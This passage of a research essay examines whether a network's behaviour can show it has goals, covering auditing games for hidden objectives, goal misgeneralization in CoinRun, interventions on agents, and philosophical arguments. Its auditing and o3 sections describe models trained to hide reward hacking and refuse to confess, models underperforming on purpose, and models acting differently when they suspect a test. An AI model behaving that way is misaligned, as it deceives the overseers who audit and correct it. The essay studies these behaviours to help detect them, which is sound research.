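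If the planner takes 10,000 bits, for example, the lead of "it wants to win" over the devices may grow by 2.3 bits a move at first, but it has to stop growing after about 4,400 moves, when it reaches about 10,000 bits. Averaged over a million moves, the lead is at most 0.01 bits a move. The network then has almost no goal if the threshold applies to the average lead per move, but it still has one if the threshold applies to the total, because a lead of 10,000 bits multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 2^10,000.

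Orseau and colleagues count the planner as a device only because they count every program as one. In the formula for predictive gain, the planner would count as goal-based. Excluding it still leaves a limit, because a copy of the network is also a program and leaves no avoidable surprise. The goal's advantage can therefore never exceed the length of the copy, which is 80 million bits for the chess network.

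Both limits assume that a device's weight does not depend on how long it takes to run. Orseau and colleagues consider replacing the ideal weights with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A device that contains a planner then loses weight for the time it spends planning as well as for its length, so there is no longer a fixed limit on how much better an agent description can do.

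How much this matters depends on how heavily we penalize computation. A planner that looks ten moves ahead in chess by trying every possibility has to consider about 590 trillion lines of play. If the penalty is one bit each time the running time doubles, this adds about 49 bits, which hardly affects the comparison. If the penalty is one bit for every million lines, it adds about 590 million bits, and the planner has no chance of coming out ahead.

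Any penalty for computation time must also apply to both agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues' method doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so one can avoid the penalty on a slow device by redescribing it as an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device does. Their remedy, counting each bit of a goal twice, is crude because it adds 200 bits to a 200-bit goal however long the planning takes. Applying the same limit on computation to both, as in the formula for predictive gain, treats them more evenly.

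Orseau and colleagues also mention that the weights could depend on the observer's computational limits and background knowledge. A strong chess player could then predict the network more easily from its goal, while a laptop could do so more easily by running the copy of the network.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A predictor's access to a network can matter as much as its computing power. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could discover a goal deliberately trained into a language model. The goal was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the trainers did not intend, and the model had also learned to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a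 different auditing game, sending prompts and reading replies was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes repeating the hidden-objective game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that analyse its internal activity. In one run, an agent used those tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model.

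A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, so more computation roughly tripled the chance of success with the same access. Access mattered too. Anthropic found that the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

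Sheshadri and colleagues varied the access more systematically. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. An agent powered by Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and finished every attempt with ten guesses. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent's success with that model depended almost entirely on its tools:

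| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into features that people can label | 8 |
| An activation oracle, a model trained to describe internal activity in words | 14 |
| A helper that writes many different openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| A helper that writes many different texts for the model to continue | 15 |

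The model was the same in every row. An investigator who could only chat with it would usually have missed its attitude to regulation, and might have reported that it had no hidden aims.

Across all the models, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the helper that writes texts to continue, a higher rate than with any tool for examining the models' internals. One of those tools lowered the rate to 22.3%. It altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra information cannot make a predictor worse, because the predictor can always ignore what doesn't help. But real investigators don't always know which information to ignore, so more access doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict.

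These audits tested whether an investigator could name a hidden behaviour, not whether a goal predicts that behaviour better than the best goal-free description. For example, "It criticises AI regulation when legislation comes up" could be a complete account without mentioning a goal. But investigators can't test a goal they haven't thought of. Even an investigator who has the weights, and can compute the model's exact reply to any prompt, still has to decide which prompts to try.

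## Does the answer depend on which inputs the network receives?

The answer depends on the choice of inputs even when nobody has hidden a goal, because the predictive gain per case is an average over the input distribution. A goal that rarely affects the network's behavior can add very little to that average.

Suppose a network that checks a chatbot's replies before users see them favours one company, and only one reply in a million concerns that company. On those replies, a prediction based on this goal is 5 nats better than one based on the best mechanistic description, so it gives about 148 times as much probability to what the network does. On all other replies, the goal makes no difference to the prediction. The average gain is then 0.000005 nats per reply. That is about 1,400 times less than the 0.01 bits that nobody would notice in a game of chess, and below any margin that someone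 would set in practice.

Yet if the network checks 100 million replies a day, it favours the company about 100 times a day. A threshold for the total gain would detect this. If the goal takes 200 bits to state, the total gain exceeds that after 28 replies about the company, or about seven hours. But this requires scoring every reply, since a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one about the company. Reporting the gain separately for each kind of input would also work, but only if someone already suspects that replies about this company should be treated as one kind.

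Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance we can predict a network's behavior by assuming it has a goal, also depends on the inputs. MacDermott and colleagues call this its main drawback and note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations.

Two mice stand at the entrance to a building with two doors. Behind the left door is a maze with 20 forks, where a single wrong turn loses the cheese. Behind the right door is a maze with 20 forks and no cheese. Both mice would find the cheese in the left-hand maze, and both would wander at random in the right-hand one. They differ only at the entrance, where the first mouse goes left and the second goes right. The first mouse makes 21 choices that all lead towards the cheese, and scores 21 × ln 2, or 14.6 nats. The second makes one choice that loses the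 cheese and 20 that cannot affect it, and scores almost zero. Its low score mostly reflects where it went, since it would have done as well as the first mouse in the left-hand maze.

### Two goals that agree in training

A network's behavior on some inputs can also fit more than one goal. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The networks learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

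In the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predict the same moves, so testing more of those levels could not show which description is better. Once the coin is moved, only the second description still predicts what the network does. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a network stays competent in new circumstances but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

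Moving the coin left open whether the network was heading right or heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training system also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the ratings. Someone who inferred the network's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the network to stop at the wall.

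These tests are strong evidence that the network did not want the coin, but much weaker evidence that it wanted something else. The rule "keep right and avoid whatever is in the way" does not specify an outcome, and it may predict the network's behavior as well as any goal does. Langosco and colleagues did not compare such a rule with a goal in CoinRun, and they say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

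They made the comparison in a small grid maze, using Orseau and colleagues' agents and devices, with every open square as a possible goal. One policy has memorised the route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On that route, the assumption that it has a goal predicts its moves 15.1 nats better than the device average does. From a new starting point, the policy moves at random, and the same assumption predicts its moves 3 nats worse. So whether this policy counts as an agent depends on where it starts.

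### What later work found

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original result and found that networks trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal activity of CoinRun networks does not represent the coin at all. If that is right, the coin played no part in these networks' choices.

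Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a wrong goal can survive even when some training levels expose it. Rewards are scaled so that the result on every level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the reward. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it may stop anywhere within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy with the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen. The arithmetic is the same as for the network that favours a company, except that here the goal can survive training because it has so little effect on the average.

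In one experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Under ordinary training, mice tended to go to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a second task, but only 1% in a third.

The researchers then had a program choose training levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the program chose those levels more often. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible result exactly, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

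Someone testing a no-goals claim could search in a similar way for the inputs on which a goal helps prediction most. The experiments also show how such a search can fail. A program that could only reuse training levels, or edit them without moving the cheese out of the corner, could not find a revealing level if training contained none. In one task, a version that had to estimate the best possible result was so misleading that it did worse than ordinary training.

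### Which inputs should count?

One option is to score predictions on the inputs the network receives in use. This shows whether assuming a goal would have helped the people who have dealt with the network so far, but it makes a no-goals claim too easy to satisfy. The network that favours a company would count as having no goals if nobody mentioned the company. A developer could make the claim true by restricting what users may ask, without changing the network. The claim might also stop being true as soon as people found a new use for the network.

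At the other extreme, the claim could cover every possible input. Then a single kind of input on which a goal helps prediction would refute it, and the claim would be false of almost every capable language model, because a prompt can give the model a goal. Averaging over all possible inputs instead makes the claim easier to satisfy. If a model's vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If they all count equally, the model's behavior on meaningful prompts barely affects the average.

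The possible inputs also include cases that nobody meant the intentional stance to cover. If Dennett's alarm clock fails to ring when full of liquid helium, that does not show that it was not designed to ring. Likewise, a chess network's response to a board with nine kings is poor evidence about whether it plays to win.

For a network, it is harder to say which inputs are like the helium. A clock's designer can say what conditions it should work in, but a trained network's developers may never have specified any. Counting only inputs like those in training would be too strict, because it would exclude the CoinRun levels that are ordinary except for a moved coin, and those seem a fair test.

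MacDermott and colleagues also suggest a third way to choose inputs, which is to change something that would matter to a system with a particular goal and keep everything else the same. They think such interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that happen to fit one set of inputs.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if an intervention changed how its actions affect the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

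Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will a mouse that goes right out of habit. We can tell them apart by changing the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and giving it enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left, because it will then usually slide to the right, while a mouse with a habit will keep going right.

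Another change can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right. Suppose its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese would then have no reason to adjust to the ice, but one that wants to be on the right still would. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to distinguish things an agent values for their own sake from things it values as a means.

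In the original conditions, "it wants cheese" predicts no better than "it goes right". Once the conditions vary, the goal predicts better, but a longer rule can match it. Under this rule, the mouse goes right if slipping and finding the cheese on the left are both unlikely or both likely, and otherwise goes left. This predicts every choice of a mouse that wants cheese, without mentioning the goal. So a system can pass Kenton and colleagues' test even though a mechanistic description predicts it just as well. Still, more varied interventions should favour the goal, because adding a wall or a second piece of cheese may require another clause in the rule but doesn't change the goal.

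Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. That seems unlikely if the devices include one that always stays still. Their stronger objection is that if a system makes just one choice between two options, recording its behaviour takes only one bit, so no goal can make the description much shorter. Interventions help by giving the predictor more behaviour to predict.

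Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of policies learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A trained policy is fixed and generally will not adapt to new conditions, but retraining it under those conditions would produce a different policy.

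If fixed weights were enough to show that a network has no goals, developers could make the claim true of many networks just by ending their training. But a network can respond to a change without new weights if its inputs include information about the change. For example, if a language model reads that someone has swapped the "save" and "delete" buttons, it can press the other button. Whether it adapts then depends on what the experimenter tells it.

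The result also depends on which facts the experimenter includes in the model. If the model includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' method will identify the position as what the mouse wants. They accept that their classifications depend on this choice. MacDermott and colleagues add that researchers can model the same situation with or without separate variables for how its parts work, and that the method finds an agent only if those variables are present.

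### Changing what a model believes

In a language model, pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend can be as hard to tell apart as reaching the coin and moving right were in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues' promise-breaking experiment separated the two goals by changing what OpenAI's o3 believed about the grader. The experiment is close to Kenton and colleagues' test because it changed what the model expected its actions to lead to.

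The researchers trained the model on invented documents about the grader's preferences, rather than stating them in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. They give examples from 2026 in which models, including GPT-5.5, thought a conflict between the grader and users or developers was a test and sided against the grader. A model's behaviour on test inputs may therefore not show what it would do in real use.

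Changing a model's beliefs about just one party did not work. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew what the method ought to find. They taught it that EU law favours a compact way of writing lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote its lists that way. From its behaviour alone, an observer might have thought it wanted to obey EU law. The researchers solved this by teaching the model that two parties had opposite preferences, so that it could not please both.

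They tested the revised method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other kinds of task, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect this model had not learned its preference well enough, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

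The results for o3 also varied with the task. Its tendency to follow the grader's preferred coding style rather than another party's rose clearly during training on short programming tasks and on the task with the promise. On longer programming exercises and tasks involving an ethical dilemma, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, since a model might reason about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

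The method is better at finding a goal than at showing that there is none. It worked reliably only after many revisions to the documents and the training, and even then the models did not always recall what they had learned when it became relevant to a task. If a new model behaved the same whatever the documents said about the grader, it might be indifferent to graders, or the documents might have failed to change what it believed while it was working.

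## Does a network that only makes accurate predictions already have a goal by this test?

Suppose a network receives weather measurements every evening and forecasts the chance of rain the next day, choosing one of eleven values from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Someone who knows nothing about the weather must treat the eleven values as equally likely, which leaves log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of surprise at each forecast. A meteorologist who sees the same measurements, but not the network's weights, can do better by assuming that the network tries to forecast accurately. If that narrows the forecast to three equally likely values, the surprise falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If stating the goal takes 200 bits, the total reduction in surprise exceeds that after 107 evenings.

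If a network has a goal whenever assuming one predicts its behavior better than chance, then a network that only makes accurate predictions has a goal. For example, a network that identifies birds in photographs has one, because anyone who knows birds can predict its answers by assuming that it tries to get them right. Even the Scientist AI would have a goal, and the better it worked, the more assuming that goal would help an expert predict its answers.

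### Is accuracy a goal?

Someone who follows Dennett could accept that such a network has a goal. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and goals comes in degrees, and the meteorologist learns something new by treating accuracy as the network's goal, whereas nobody learns anything new by treating a lectern as wanting to stay where it is. "This network has no goals" would then be false of every competent network, but a network's developers could claim instead that accuracy is its only goal. That would still be worth knowing, because if they had secretly trained the network to raise its rain forecasts on doubtful days to please an umbrella company, the meteorologist could predict those forecasts better by assuming a second goal than by assuming accuracy alone.

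The other option is to count only goals about something beyond the output itself. A difference between chess and forecasting supports this restriction: we have to consider what will happen after a chess move to work out whether it is the best one, but we can work out an accurate forecast of tomorrow's rain without considering what anyone will do with it. The rule "it outputs the probability of rain given the measurements" makes the same predictions as "it tries to forecast accurately", is about as short, and doesn't mention anything the network might bring about. If the baseline includes that rule, the goal of accuracy has no predictive gain.

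This works for rain because forecasts don't change the weather. But a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, by frightening customers into withdrawing their money. Suppose a published forecast of 5% would leave the bank with a 5% chance of failing, while a forecast of 90% would start a panic and raise the chance to 90%. Both forecasts would be correct, so we couldn't predict which one the network would give from the rule "it outputs the probability of failure". A network with the goal of getting the best accuracy score would give 5%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for failure, 0 for survival), its average penalty would be 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. We could therefore predict something from the goal of accuracy that we couldn't predict from the rule. It would also be a goal about the world, since the network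 would be choosing its forecast to make the bank's future easier to predict.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

Accuracy is at least a goal that someone might have thought of before seeing the forecasts. If we allow any goal at all, we can find one to fit every network. For example, a utility function could give 1 when the network produces the output it would produce for that input, and 0 otherwise. Any deterministic network maximises this function, including a forecaster that always outputs 40% and one that gets every forecast backwards.

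A goal also fits any behaviour if it gives every outcome the same utility, because every choice is then equally good. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this result to papers by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng from 1998 and 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. Abel and colleagues add that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They conclude that we need some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

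Counting both length and surprise already excludes these two extremes. The constant utility function leaves all 3.5 bits of surprise at every forecast, so it predicts no better than assuming that every value is equally likely. The function that rewards whatever the network does takes as many bits to state as a copy of the network, and the copy predicts just as well.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a competence

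Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a problem that counting bits does not solve. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so the machine would have to infer both a reward function, which scores the person's actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce exactly what the person does.

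Even if the machine already knows the person's whole policy, so that watching for longer cannot help, every reward function fits some planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the person's actual policy fits whatever we say the person wants.

One might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they describe three explanations that are nearly as short as any can be. Applied to the weather network, they are:

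- The network wants nothing, and its planner gives these forecasts regardless of what it wants.
- The network wants to give exactly the forecasts it gives, and its planner picks whatever scores highest at once.
- The network wants to avoid giving exactly those forecasts, and its planner picks whatever scores lowest.

Their proof is short. Take the simplest explanation that fits, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy. From the policy, a few more instructions produce any of the three explanations above. If those instructions take at most *c* bits, then

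length of the explanation with no goal ≤ length of the simplest explanation + *c*,

and the same holds for the other two. In a reasonable programming language *c* is small, though one could invent a language in which it isn't.

A further problem is that assuming the opposite goal can predict the same outputs. "It wants to forecast accurately and is good at it" predicts the same outputs as "it wants to forecast badly and always does the opposite of what would achieve this". The second explanation is only slightly longer, because it adds only two minus signs, one to the goal and one to how the network pursues it. No further evidence will distinguish the two explanations.

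Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the three above, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person at different times, so choosing one of them takes information that the behaviour does not contain. The conjecture is plausible for people, but less so for a network whose developers trained it on one simple reward, because a planner that picks the forecast with the best expected score can be specified very briefly.

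The explanation with no goal doesn't prove that every network can be explained without one, because the goal may be inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure ignores running time, so the shortest program for a chess network's policy might well contain the goal of winning and a search for moves that lead to it. Even if we called this program "a planner that ignores its goal", it would still count as goal-based under the rule for telling goal-based descriptions from mechanistic ones. A planner that looked up each move in a table would have no goal, but the table would be far too long for anyone to write down.

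Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore does little to show that a network has no goals, but it limits what we can learn from a positive result. All the explanations that fit the network's behavior make identical predictions, so the predictive test can show that some goal helps without showing which one is the network's own. People choose between them using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that someone who reliably gets a result was not trying to avoid it. The choice makes no difference to a person using the forecasts to predict rain, but it would matter a great deal if a machine inferred the goal in order to help achieve it, because a machine that inferred the opposite goal would work to make the forecasts worse.

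### Three restrictions on goals

One way to deal with goals that fit any behavior is to penalize complicated ones, as the predictive gain does by adding the length of the goal to its total. Accuracy remains a candidate because it is easy to state. MacDermott and colleagues mention this remedy, but for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) they instead let the researcher decide which variables a goal can be about. If those variables include the system's own actions, and the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

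For the weather network, we could restrict goals to what people do after seeing the forecast. Suppose that it forecasts only "rain" or "dry" and is always right, that it rains on one day in ten, and that people carry umbrellas exactly when it forecasts rain. The goal "it wants people to leave their umbrellas at home" then scores 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum of 0.69, because the network usually forecasts dry weather. As with the thermostat, the score is high only because the baseline is chance. This supposed goal doesn't improve on the predictions we get from the rule that the network forecasts whatever the measurements support.

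If the goal can also depend on the weather, the goal that people carry umbrellas when it rains, and only then, gets the full 0.69. This is a goal about the world, but we can't distinguish it from accuracy by looking at the forecasts. To tell them apart, we would have to change the effects of the forecasts, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse on ice. Suppose people began to do the opposite of what the network advised, and the network's inputs included this fact. A network with the umbrella goal would start forecasting rain on dry days and sun on wet ones, while a network that only reports what the measurements support would not change its forecasts.

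MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the more distant one. They conclude that a system with a goal about next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. Someone claiming that a network has no goals can therefore test a nearby outcome, where a low score can rule out many distant goals at once. But the outcome must not be too close to the network's output. The weather network influences people only through the forecast on their screens, and any deterministic network would score high for that forecast because it is a copy of the network's output.

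It isn't always obvious where the output ends, because, as Abel and colleagues point out, there are usually several reasonable places to draw the line between a system and its surroundings. If the developers count the website that displays the forecasts as part of the system, they exclude goals about the website too. A researcher can also exclude too much. MacDermott and colleagues warn that when a system takes instructions, the outcome has to include the instruction, because otherwise the system may seem to have different goals for no reason.

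A third restriction, which MEG already includes, is that the system must be able to affect the outcome. The weather network cannot make it rain, so rain does not count as its goal. But it can affect whether its forecast matches the weather by changing the forecast. The restriction therefore still allows accuracy as a goal, and also the goal of producing whatever outputs the network produces.

Each restriction changes what a developer claims by saying that the weather network has no goals:

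| Restriction | Is accuracy still a possible goal? | What "no goals" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Add the length of the goal to the total | Yes, but it has no gain if the baseline includes "it outputs the probability of rain" | No goal saves more bits than it takes to state |
| Leave the network's outputs out of the outcome | No | No goal about the effects of its forecasts helps predict them |
| Require that the network can affect the outcome | Yes | No goal that it could advance at present helps predict it |

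The claim in the second row matters most for safety, because a network that isn't trying to affect anything beyond its answers has no reason to deceive people or stop them switching it off. That claim still needs the other two restrictions, and what the network can affect may change. For example, if someone let the network direct aircraft that seed clouds, the claim in the third row would have to cover rain as well.

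### Whose goals are in a language model's text?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in human writing, so "it tries to predict the text accurately" describes the same kind of goal as the weather network's. We can infer little about what the model will write from this goal alone. Suppose the text is a play in which a detective has just asked a thief where the necklace is. To guess the next line, we have to consider what the thief wants. The thief wants to avoid arrest, so the answer will probably be a lie. The same model also writes the lines of the detective, who wants the truth.

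Suppose a model writes for two characters equally often. The characters want opposite things, and each, given two options, chooses the one that suits them 90% of the time. Knowing which character is speaking and what that character wants saves a predictor about 0.53 bits per choice. The predictor saves nothing by attributing either character's desire to the model as a whole, because across all its text the model picks each option half the time.

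*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses what in a language model could have goals. To avoid arguing about whether language models really believe or want anything, Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if people can interpret its behaviour as coming from that desire, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. For example, if a chatbot has a quasi-desire to be as helpful as possible, and a quasi-belief that a certain solution would help most, it will normally give that solution. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent on some subjects, but thinks they are consistent enough on others to be interpreted this way.

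The predictive no-goals claim is only that goals do not help predict what a network does, so it is about quasi-desires. Someone who thinks a machine could never really want anything may still agree with Chalmers that it has quasi-desires, and would then have to reject the predictive claim. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a language model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. They may have to, but we can find out whether a goal improves predictions without deciding this.

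Chalmers argues that quasi-desires belong to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) that attributing beliefs and desires to a model does not predict its behaviour adequately. A single conversation may also involve more than one network, because some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model from one reply to the next. Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-agent with the whole thread of the conversation, while *Where is the Mind?* favours identifying it with one model's part in that conversation.

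Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that the characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense and plausibly have minds. They start with a character that doesn't have one. Roberta and Callum are playing the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's behaviour from her desire to keep order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about what the queen is like. The second explanation needs only two minds instead of four, and it still works when Roberta stops acting to argue about the rules, so the queen has no mind of her own.

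Keeling and Street deny that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, with the network in Roberta's place, because they see no coherent mind behind the character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and they cite evidence that, outside conversations with a user, chat models behave much like models that have had only the first stage of training. These models can produce strings of formatted data that make no sense as the work of someone with beliefs and desires. Keeling and Street argue that we can at best predict the network from the design stance, as something that predicts the next token, or from the physical stance.

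They also consider the possibility that users only imagine the character, as the castaway Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball called Wilson is his friend. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each predicted what Wilson would do based on its supposed personality, nothing the ball did would make their predictions agree. But two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and see what happens.

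This shows that the character's behaviour has a pattern, but not that desires are the best way to describe it. "It refuses questions about explosives" is just as easy to check and mentions no desire. Keeling and Street point out that users tend to choose psychological explanations, and take this as a sign that those explanations are efficient. This is weak evidence, since Chuck chose a psychological explanation for a volleyball. They do not compare, in bits, a description that uses desires with a goal-free rule, so the case for a predictive gain remains informal.

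"It continues the text in a likely way" applies more widely than any description of a character, because it covers strings of data as well as conversations. But to use it to predict a conversation, we still have to work out what the character wants, just as Callum has to know what Roberta believes about the queen. The prediction therefore depends on the character's desires, whether we attribute them to the character or treat them as part of the text that the network is continuing. The predictive test measures how much those desires help, but does not settle whose they are.

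Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. If a chatbot asks about a traveller's budget, we can suppose that it wants to know and predict that its next suggestions will take the answer into account. This works as long as the chatbot stays in the role of a travel agent. A goal that belonged to the model more generally would have to help predict its behaviour across many roles. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine both models' dispositions to act and their internal representations.

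Further training blurs the distinction between network and character, because it often gives a model a default character, such as a helpful assistant. If one of the two characters with opposite desires in the earlier example is now an assistant that appears in 95% of conversations, attributing its desire to the whole network saves about 0.42 bits per choice. That is most of the 0.53 bits saved by knowing which character is speaking. A developer who says that such a network has no goals of its own, only characters that have them, would still have to explain why one character's goal predicts so much of what the network does.

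## Can goals and predictability come apart?

The predictive test is based only on a system's behavior, and several philosophers think this is the wrong basis for deciding whether it has goals. Their counterexamples are systems that behave just as if they had a goal but seem to have none, and systems that seem to have a goal that doesn't help anyone predict anything.

### A machine that looks up every answer

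In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible answer.

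Block's machine, which he used to make a point about intelligence, is just as much a problem for a theory of goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants to get home for supper. Someone who knows this can predict that the machine's answers will get shorter as the hour runs out. Predicting this mechanistically would mean consulting the list, which is far too long, so the goal has a large predictive gain even though the machine only searches a list. Lengthening the list makes it more useful to attribute a goal to the machine without making the machine any cleverer.

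In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Assuming that Jones wants to win predicts his moves fairly well, since they are all a grandmaster's moves. But "he copies the other board" is shorter and always right, so the goal has no predictive gain for anyone who can see both boards. This fits Block's view that Jones's play is no evidence of intelligence. The predictive test conflicts with Block's view of the machine but not with his view of Jones, because only Jones's method has a short description.

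One objection is that Block's machine could never exist. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. At a hundred sentences an hour, that allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could store only one reply to each thing the other person might say, but they would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies to cover fifty remarks from that person. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the theory he is attacking is an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to hold in every case we can describe without contradiction.

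In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) denies that a theory of mind has to meet this standard, and compares beliefs with magnets. We could define a magnet as something that attracts iron, or as something whose atoms are aligned in a certain way. If physicists found an object with only one of these properties, they would have a bigger problem than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the two occurring together. Dennett thinks believers' behaviour and inner workings are linked in a similar way, and that merely imaginary exceptions don't matter.

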